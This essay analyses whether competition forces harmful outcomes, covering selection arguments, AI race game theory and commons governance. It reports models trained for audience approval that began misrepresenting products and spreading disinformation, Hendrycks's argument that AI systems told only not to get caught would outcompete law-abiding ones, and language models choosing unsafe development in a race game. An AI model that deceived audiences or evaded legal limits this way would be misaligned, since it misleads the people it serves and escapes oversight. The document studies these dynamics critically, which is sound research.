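- Spare resources let people do things that do not help them compete. Minds that copy themselves quickly would use up the surplus.
- Physical limits sometimes make cruelty inefficient. A slave owner who worked people to exhaustion got less out of them, but drugs and tracking devices could change that.
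- Many competitions reward things that people want, since companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. A coffee plantation also needs workers who are willing to work there, until it buys robots.
- People coordinate, through governments, customs and professional rules. Technology may help them do it, but it can also make dangerous trade impossible to trace or stop.

Nintil objects that Alexander mixes different problems together. One of his cases is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1, so nobody makes any money. If every farm bought a $300 filter, they would all earn $700, but any farmer who switched his off would earn $999. Nintil's solution is a contract that takes effect only once every farmer has signed it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. This is a collective action problem among people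 who can see what is wrong and talk about it. Whether they solve it is weak evidence about uploads whose tastes have changed over a thousand generations, so Alexander's everyday examples support his long-run conclusion less than one might expect from their number.

### Whether sacrifice makes a competitor grow faster

Zvi disputes the third step, unequal growth. He thinks people who despair about competition treat every market as perfectly competitive. Perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, an identical product, complete information and costless transport, among other things, and it forces the price down to the cost of making one more unit. Sellers then have no slack, meaning resources or freedom beyond what they need to survive, and a rival who finds any saving can undercut them. Few real markets are like this. A bakery with loyal customers can close on Sundays and still be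 in business ten years later.

He adds that giving up slack is rarely more efficient. He suggests that people mostly do it to be seen doing it, though he admits that he has not yet justified this. He then revisits Alexander's cases and says that growers do not keep putting poison in the coffee, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence. He concludes that such consistently good outcomes are not luck.

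Bostrom warns against trusting a good record too much, because even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, the survivors would still look back on an unbroken run of success. But this warning applies only to disasters that leave no observers, and poisoned coffee would leave many, so its rarity is evidence that something restrains competition.

However, the evidence covers only a short time. An advantage of 0.1 per cent a year would raise a type from 50 per cent of the population to about 57 per cent in three centuries, which would be easy to miss among everything else that changed. The same advantage would take a type from one in a million to half the population in about 13,800 years. Zvi limits his claim to nearer problems and accepts that his reply would fail against an extremely powerful AI.

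Nintil questions how selfish the competitors are. If people are 95 per cent selfish rather than 100, some customers will pay extra for hand-picked coffee and some workers will refuse to join a company they despise, so the ruthless company may have no growth advantage. Companies can also look ahead and learn from each other, whereas biological evolution has no foresight. Nintil cites studies that found no race to the bottom among countries in air pollution or environmental certification, but some signs of one in labour law.

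Selection also acts on partly unselfish people, though. Suppose that everyone's wealth earns 4 per cent a year, that selfish people reinvest all their earnings, and that unselfish people give away a twentieth of theirs, so their wealth grows at 3.8 per cent. If selfish people began with a millionth of the wealth, they would need about 6,900 years to own half. Mild unselfishness could therefore last a very long time, though not necessarily forever, and unselfish people could use that time to change the rules.

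Tomasik reports a more ambitious reply from Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013). Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both are patient, they will at first do much the same things to gather resources, defend themselves, and stop the other from taking everything. They grow equally fast, so s is zero and their shares stay constant. "What natural selection selects for is patience," Christiano writes. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, whatever they want the money for. Selfishness may have done better in the past because most creatures act for the short term, so those that liked helping others did so immediately, while those that liked power acquired it.

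Tomasik thinks some altruism could plausibly survive this way, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Corporations and rich people already plan strategically, and he does not see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Egoists who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient as altruists. He also thinks much of today's kindness comes from emotions that competition might eliminate.

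A further problem is when to stop saving. If an altruist spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year on making people happy, her wealth grows about one percentage point a year more slowly than that of an otherwise identical rival who spends nothing. She has to postpone the spending to keep her share, and if the competition never ends, she can never spend. The reply works much better if competition will end one day, or if people can protect their savings from rivals who keep growing. But it protects the hobbies and friendships people enjoy now less well than their aims for the distant future.

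### Whether the faster type takes everything

A type that always grows more slowly than its competitors may still survive. Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Beings who keep their consciousness and their pleasures might run out of resources and die, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would use resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants existing communities to survive could reasonably think it much less bad.

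Whether the slower type survives depends partly on whether its property is secure. Bostrom doubts that it would be, since powerful rivals might rob the slower type or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Yet he does not think that even open war would necessarily wipe it out, because people and uploads, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can form alliances. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, some of the less efficient ones might join the winning side early, and their allies could not abandon them afterwards. He considers this a costly and risky way to reach safety.

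A larger unit can also suppress selection among its parts. A cancer cell copies itself faster than its neighbours and spreads until the body dies, and the cancer dies with it. Tomasik gives multicellular organisms and ant colonies as examples of competitors that came to work together. Countries could try something similar with taxes. If uploads that outsource their thinking grow by 3 per cent a year and other uploads grow by 2 per cent, a tax that slows the first group's growth by one percentage point would keep each group's share constant without a ban.

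But a body that controls its cells competes better with other bodies, whereas on Bostrom's assumptions a country that protects its less productive residents competes worse with other countries. Selection would then resume between countries. A country could keep protecting these residents only if doing so slowed its growth very little, if other countries did the same, or if they could not exploit the difference.

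### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies will want different kinds of system, developers will reuse code, data and designs from earlier ones, and users will adopt some more than others. Competition will also push companies to hand more decisions to AI. A system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so he expects less constrained systems to win. New generations of AI could appear within minutes of each other. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether intended or not.

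These conditions ensure that some systems spread more than others, but they don't determine which ones. Having the option to break the law helps a system spread only if the gain exceeds the fines and the loss of customers. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread. Which of the two spreads depends on whether buyers can tell them apart. He also accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition.

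El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models purely to win an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products from Amazon descriptions, campaigning for election candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two messages about an item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought of the messages and which they preferred.

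El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority had chosen. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards they matched each trained model against its untrained original and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content. The table gives the text-feedback results, with harmful content as a percentage of messages before and after training.

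| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate against original | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| **Elections:** win rate against original | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| **Social media:** win rate against original | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
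| Encouraged unsafe behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which reflects an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's social media posts.

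Harm did not always rise with success. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products over 50 per cent more often, but the extra deception brought almost no gain, as it won only 50.08 per cent of its sales contests. Llama's posts did better with the audience but contained less disinformation. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales messages to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that the training made the messages more persuasive, but it does not show that people chose them because of the false claims.

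Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the experiment's name to Alexander's essay and asserts that the evolutionary forces he described apply to AI agents in exactly the same way. The experiment cannot establish that, because it covers one round of training rather than many generations, and its simulated customers never received the product, discovered a lie or switched to another seller. It also included no courts to fine sellers and no developers to reject winning messages that were false. It does show that a developer who rewards only approval can get more deception without asking for it, which is part of what Hendrycks needs for his third step. It is still unknown how much faster a deceptive system would spread in a real market, and for how long.

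### Checking a selection argument

To test the claim that companies run entirely by AI will displace companies that employ people, we should first ask what passes from one generation of companies to the next. If a company can dismiss its staff one year and hire people again the next, the switch to AI may spread without any company going under, and a change in the law could reverse it quickly.

We also need to know the AI-run companies' advantage in growth, which is not the same as an advantage in productivity. A company that produces more but pays the difference to its shareholders may grow no faster than its rivals. With a growth advantage of 2 per cent a year, AI-run companies would take about 230 years to go from 1 per cent of the economy to half, and anyone making the claim would have to explain why the advantage should outlast two centuries of new inventions and laws. With an advantage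 of 20 per cent, the same change would take only about 23 years.

The advantage of AI-run companies might also shrink as they spread. Customers may pay more for human service once it becomes scarce, so both kinds of company could survive. Human-staffed companies with only 1 per cent of a much larger economy could employ as many people as work today, provided they could still afford land and energy. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore say whether human-staffed companies will vanish or only shrink as a share of the economy.

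A government could cancel a 2 per cent growth advantage with a tax, and the selection argument would then fail for companies that sell only within its borders. For companies that compete abroad, the argument would fail only if other governments imposed a similar tax.

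## Testing the claim that rivals must race

A government that taxes AI-run companies has to worry about governments that do not. People make a similar argument about rivals of every kind. Each would prefer a slower pace and would slow down if the others did, but would lose too much by slowing down alone, so they all race. Since this argument is about choices rather than selection, we can test it by asking whether restraint could be an equilibrium.

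If two bakeries choose only once whether to open or close, both closing cannot be a stable outcome, because an owner who gets 3 when both close could get 5 by opening alone. Most rivals meet more than once, though, and what they expect to happen later can change what is best for them now.

### How the future can make restraint pay

Suppose the owners face the same choice every week, and each threatens, as Nash described, to stay closed on Sundays until either bakery opens on one, and then to open every Sunday for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let w be the weight an owner gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's, which combines the chance that there will be a next week with how much she cares about it. If the chance is 90 per cent and she values next week's money at 95 per cent of this week's, w is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

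An owner who keeps closing gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1−w). An owner who opens gets 5 this week and 1 in every later week, or 5 + w/(1−w). Closing is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1−w) + w, which means that w must be at least 0.5. If T is the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect, the general condition is:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

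Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when cheating gains little or when the punishment for it is severe. If opening alone paid 3.5 instead of 5, a weight of 0.2 would be enough. If both bakeries still earned 2.8 each when both opened every week, the weight would have to be about 0.91, because the punishment would barely reduce their earnings.

Slow detection makes the plan harder to sustain. If an owner needs k weeks to notice that her rival has opened, the rival collects 5 a week for k weeks, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of three weeks, w has to be at least 0.79. A last week that both owners know about is even worse for the plan. Neither has anything to lose by opening in that week, so both will. The threat of punishment in the week before is then empty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. A steady chance of another week avoids this problem.

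Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers cannot rely on repeated interaction to sustain cooperation, because it works only if players are patient, play forever and observe each other's actions perfectly. These requirements are stricter than necessary. A steady chance of another round can be enough, and slow detection means that players must value the future more, but not always more than they can. The paper, which is preliminary and was written with AI assistance, also defines a "structural tragedy" partly as a situation in which defecting benefits each player more whatever the others do. Whether this is true of AI development is the point in dispute. Dasdan cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, but the behavior of armies already at war is weak evidence of how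 rivals at peace would act.

### Restraint that depends on trust

In some rivalries, neither side has to be threatened into cooperating. Game theorists illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, so each will wait for the stag if he expects the other to.

The bakeries would be in a stag hunt if the townspeople resented Sunday trading so much that an owner who opened alone got 2 instead of 5. Each owner would then do best by matching her rival, closing if the rival closes (3 rather than 2) and opening if the rival opens (1 rather than 0). It is therefore an equilibrium for both to close and also for both to open. An owner who thinks her rival will close with probability p expects 3p from closing and 2p + (1−p) from opening, so she should close if p is more than a half. A false rumour that the other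 bakery is about to open could be enough to make both owners open.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the original payoffs still apply and each owner chooses once between the grim trigger and opening every week. With w at 0.6, an owner who uses the trigger gets 7.5 if the rival also uses it and 1.5 if the rival always opens. An owner who always opens gets 6.5 against the trigger and 2.5 against a rival who always opens. The trigger is therefore the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to use it. With w at 0.9, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough, because the owner risks one bad week for a long run of good ones.

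The claim that rivals must race needs evidence that their rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma in any one week. It also needs evidence that the rivals care too little about the future, would notice cheating too late, or trust each other too little to start cooperating.

### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) examines a race that can end before anyone can be punished. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

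Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.7, the next team has 0.5, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.2, the second team can win while still taking some care. The leader therefore takes only as much care as its lead allows, a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between teams. To their surprise, they found that information also increases it. Both effects appear in the simplest version of their model, in which the teams' capabilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and every team again considers losing as bad as a disaster.

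| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader has less room for safety. Information makes the race less safe because a team that knows it is behind has nothing to gain from being careful, and the leader has to allow for that. Openness therefore may not always calm a race. But in the model each team decides only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's recklessness by changing course. The results fit a short sprint to a decisive invention better than years of competition between firms that watch each other.

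### When two firms can pace themselves

After several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled the longer kind of competition in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability and the safety threshold rise at the same rate.

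The danger depends on D, the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. There is no risk when D is zero or less. Above the threshold, a disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may jump as soon as the firm crosses the threshold and may rise further with D, though never at an increasing rate. At a hazard rate of 0.10 a year, the chance of a disaster is about 9.5 per cent within one year and 63 per cent within ten. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the risk at once, because the dangerous systems already exist. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

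Before a disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Consider two firms that start level on the threshold, with a constant hazard above it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α−β) and they run no risk. Measured in years of current profit, the total value to each firm is 1/(r − g(α−β)). If both race, their profits grow at α−β, but the hazard works like an extra discount, and each firm's value is 1/(r − (α−β) + λ). Pacing is worth more to both when:

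λ > (1−g)(α−β)

If the safety speed is 0.5 and α−β is 0.2, joint pacing beats joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.10. This comparison assumes that both firms do the same thing, so it does not yet show whether either would keep pacing. In the one-shot bakery game, both owners also prefer that both close, but neither does.

The equilibrium conditions come from Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold. It divides the possibilities into three regions:

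- If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If it is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but a plan to race in every situation is not.

When the hazard varies with D, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

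The lower limit is identical to the joint-payoff comparison because a firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff on its own. A firm that races from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger whether or not its rival races, and its profits are at least as high as if both raced. If it prefers joint racing to joint pacing, no threat from its rival can deter it from racing.

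The upper limit concerns a firm that has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing down on the threshold lets the leader avoid risk until the rival catches up, but it loses some of its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more, if it races at once, so it races. The same leader would slow down if its rival would also do so after catching up. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does.

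The illustrative values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3 produce all three regions, with limits at 0.10 and 0.25.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing | None |
| 0.11 | 4.76 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 4.6 years |
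| 0.30 | 2.50 | 5 | Pacing | Any |

The last column applies their result on hidden capabilities. Firms often use a new system internally before they release it. Suppose a system becomes visible to rivals, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.15, a firm whose rival never responded would get 10 from racing, twice the value of pacing. If the delay is at most 1.8 years, the race that follows discovery lowers the firm's payoff enough to deter it from racing in secret. At a hazard of 0.11, the firms have much less to lose from a race, so even a six-month delay would undo the pacing arrangement.

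Information about a rival's progress makes things worse in the race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe, but it helps here because these firms can respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Higher risk and faster safety progress both favour pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the two limits in the example to 0.04 and 0.10. Faster safety work makes racing somewhat less dangerous, but it also lets pacing firms grow nearly as fast as racing ones, and the second effect is at least as strong. Patience determines the outcome of the repeated bakery game, but it does not affect the limits here when the hazard is constant. A firm that starts to race gains no head start if its rival sees it immediately.

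Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not reach it. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause for up to about a year to let safety catch up. If they were above it by more than half a year of full-speed development, they would race instead of pausing. Two firms already racing side by side are also stuck, because neither can lower the frontier by stopping alone, as a leader could. With any delay in disclosure, both firms racing remains a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard.

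Self-interest doesn't necessarily lead firms to choose safety, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that when r + λ is less than α and the hazard is in the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. In this analysis, the only cost of a disaster is the firms' own lost profits. A firm that also cared about everyone else would pace at lower hazards.

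So the model supports the claim that rivals must race when they think the danger is small, but not the claim that they must always race. It assumes that safety work proceeds at the same speed whatever the firms do, that there are only two firms, and that both know exactly where the threshold is. Different assumptions could change the answer. The model also leaves out the possibility that the first firm to reach some level could shut the other out for good, which would make a lead worth more and pacing harder to sustain.

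### People and language models in a race

Real people don't always play equilibrium strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which players recruited online were paired as rival companies. In each round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Safe paid 1 if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Unsafe paid 2.4 and 2 in the same two cases. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

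The company that was ahead at the end won 100, or each got 50 if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A company that finished behind faced no such risk.

In a nine-round game, two players who always played Safe would get 59 each. Two who always played Unsafe could expect about 61 each at the lowest risk level, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four simple strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and starting with either Safe or Unsafe and then copying the rival's last move. At the low and middle risk levels, always playing Unsafe and starting Unsafe then copying are both equilibria. At the highest level, the only equilibrium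 is to start Safe and then copy.

The players did not follow this pattern closely. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less Unsafe play at 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. A player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. Play may have been similar at the two risk levels because a single Unsafe move carries little risk at either. Against a rival who is always Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and the player can expect about 103 at 60 per cent and 99 at 90 per cent, compared with 59 from staying Safe throughout.

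After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. When a player was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

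The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated relationship was slightly reversed. These results come from exploratory analyses, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

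The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition added to risk-taking. A setback harmed only the company that took the risk, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both. Still, players answered Unsafe with Unsafe, which fits the idea that restraint depends on the rival's restraint and suggests that an early reckless move can be hard to undo.

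Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the human players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but a model can match that average without playing like a person. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar games into eleven types, people had played all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games belonged to three.

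Every player faced the same rules and payoffs, so the incentives left a great deal of room for different behaviour. But no player was eliminated for losing, and human winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. If only winners could enter the next race, the remaining players might be more reckless on average, even if no individual changed how they played.

The models may not have understood what they were doing. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time. The results were also sensitive to wording. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). When the prompt described the company's executive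 as having a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Such results are a poor guide to how AI systems would act if companies let them make real decisions about development.

### The case for racing

None of this yet shows what game the real rivals are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI agents that match the most competent people at every cognitive task. The case rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that the first to control it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that some other country is racing or soon will.

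Supporters of racing often accept that AGI could be dangerous. But they argue that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to use in their work, so slowing down would also slow safety research. They also say that delay would postpone cures and economic growth. And if AI can speed up its own development, a small lead might quickly become a very large one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the argument with a series of payoffs. Each row of the table gives one country's payoffs at one stage of their reply.

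| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After questioning the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff from a joint race because they think its supporters concentrate on one danger, an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Technical research might solve that, but it would not by itself stop a ruler from misusing an obedient system, a frightened rival from starting a war, or companies from gradually handing control to machines. Laws and treaties take time that a race does not allow. Racing also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of systems before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little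 use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

A one-step lead may also be too small for a country to dominate its rival. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and the rival could prevent that by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Very fast progress could produce a larger lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

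At this point, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant, since in the third row it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that countries that cooperate can also share safety research and reduce the risk of war. This step needs the most support because it assumes that cooperation works, and an agreement that each side suspects the other of breaking would not be worth 5.

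They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and with good reason. With the payoffs in the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If racing alone paid 4 and a joint race 3, the game would still be a stag hunt, but that chance would have to be more than three in four. Restraint is possible in a stag hunt, but how much trust it requires depends on the payoffs.

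The strongest reason to race is a belief that the rival will race anyway, since racing then has a payoff of 1 and stopping has a payoff of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain of this. If a joint race were bad enough, even being dominated might be preferable. The choice then depends largely on whether stopping alone would reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it would not, because a rival that starts level and races alone creates the same hazard. But if the danger comes mainly from competitors being close together, a rival with nobody close behind might take more care, as the leading team does in Armstrong's model when the teams are far apart.

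Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly answer that nobody is certain to race, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still think that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the second is not an independent check on the first. If they are right, an American decision to race could prompt China to race too, though a country that waited for proof that its rival was racing would have lost time if they are wrong.

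### When rivals disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms have the same estimate of the hazard, but real rivals may differ a great deal in their estimates. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

We can extend the example above to firms that disagree about the hazard of racing. Firm A thinks it is 0.15 and firm B thinks it is 0.05. A values joint pacing at 5 and joint racing at 4, so it wants to pace. B also values joint pacing at 5 but expects at least 6.67 from racing, whatever A does, so it will race. If the two firms are level, A would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the danger, so it races too, even though it believes this is a mistake for both of them. The outcome therefore depends on the lower estimate of the hazard rather than the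 average, which is 0.10.

This makes restraint less likely as the number of competitors grows. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of thinking the hazard too low to justify pacing, the chance that at least one thinks so is 19 per cent with two competitors and 65 per cent with ten. The most optimistic developer may determine how fast the others move, even if it is badly wrong and nearly all of them know it.

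A could try to pay B to slow down. A would pay at most 1 year of current profit to avoid a race, but B would want at least 1.67, so they could not agree. If B's estimate were 0.08 instead, B would expect about 5.56 from racing and would accept 0.56. The two could then make a deal without agreeing about the risk, provided that somebody could enforce it. Evidence could also lead B to slow down if it raised B's estimate above 0.10, even if B remained less worried than A.

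Rivals can also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of it are often unreliable, so two countries could reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They worry mainly that each side might expect to win a war, but a race could start if each side instead believed it was behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. If two firms are level but each thinks it is behind, both will race, and each will take the other's speed as proof that it is behind.

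## Checking the claim against cases of restraint

If rivals always had to race, they would never hold back for long from anything that gave one of them an advantage. Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that such restraint has almost never lasted. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) summarises his examples. The Ottoman Empire did without the printing press until 1727, and Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both societies eventually adopted the technology they had kept out.

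Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds little evidence that the Ottomans ever banned printing altogether and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain why the empire seemed backward. If Japan did keep foreign technology out for almost 300 years, its case counts against the claim it is cited to support, that nobody can do this.

### What to record about each case

People leave many technologies unused only because they don't want them, so a long list of unused technologies proves little. For each case, we need to know what a defector stood to gain, which is less when there is a good substitute. We also need to know how easily the others would have noticed, since slow detection made restraint harder to sustain in the bakery game. The number of actors matters because one defector may be enough to ruin an arrangement. We should also record how long the restraint lasted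 and what would probably have happened without it.

The hardest part is establishing what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* points out that people often wrongly assume an event was certain because it happened. For example, if a state gave up a weapon, and its chance of doing so was 60 per cent without a treaty and 70 per cent with one, the treaty added 10 percentage points, not the 40 implied by treating the outcome as certain. Harrison's estimates of this kind for protest movements are rough because he spent only a few hours on each case.

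### The Alanya fishery

From 1960, more and more fishermen set nets off Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. They crowded the best spots and set their nets so close together that they cut off each other's fish. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes the system the fishermen worked out over about 15 years. Each September, they met in a coffee house, listed the fishing sites and drew lots for them. Every boat then moved one site east each day until January, when the fish turned back and the boats began moving west. In 1985 there were 40 boats and 37 sites, so three boats sat out each day, and each boat could use its nets on about 92 per cent of days.

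A fisherman who cheated could gain a day at a better site, but the crew whose turn it was would find him there. The others might shun him, exclude him from later lotteries or threaten him with violence. The fishermen left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it was not legally binding, and only half of the roughly 100 fishermen belonged to the cooperative that oversaw it. Kaivanto (2018) argues that a lottery needs other arrangements to support it where some sites yield far more than others. Daily rotation probably helped in Alanya, because a crew that drew a poor site would reach a good one within weeks.

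The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the case famous in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared communities that had managed a shared resource successfully with others that had failed, and found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
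- monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- a right to organise that the government does not challenge
- for larger systems, smaller organisations nested within bigger ones

Ostrom rated Alanya's arrangement fragile because it lacked some of these features, including clear limits on who could fish. She also studied two Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where the fishers had not solved their problems. So agreement was possible in Alanya but far from certain.

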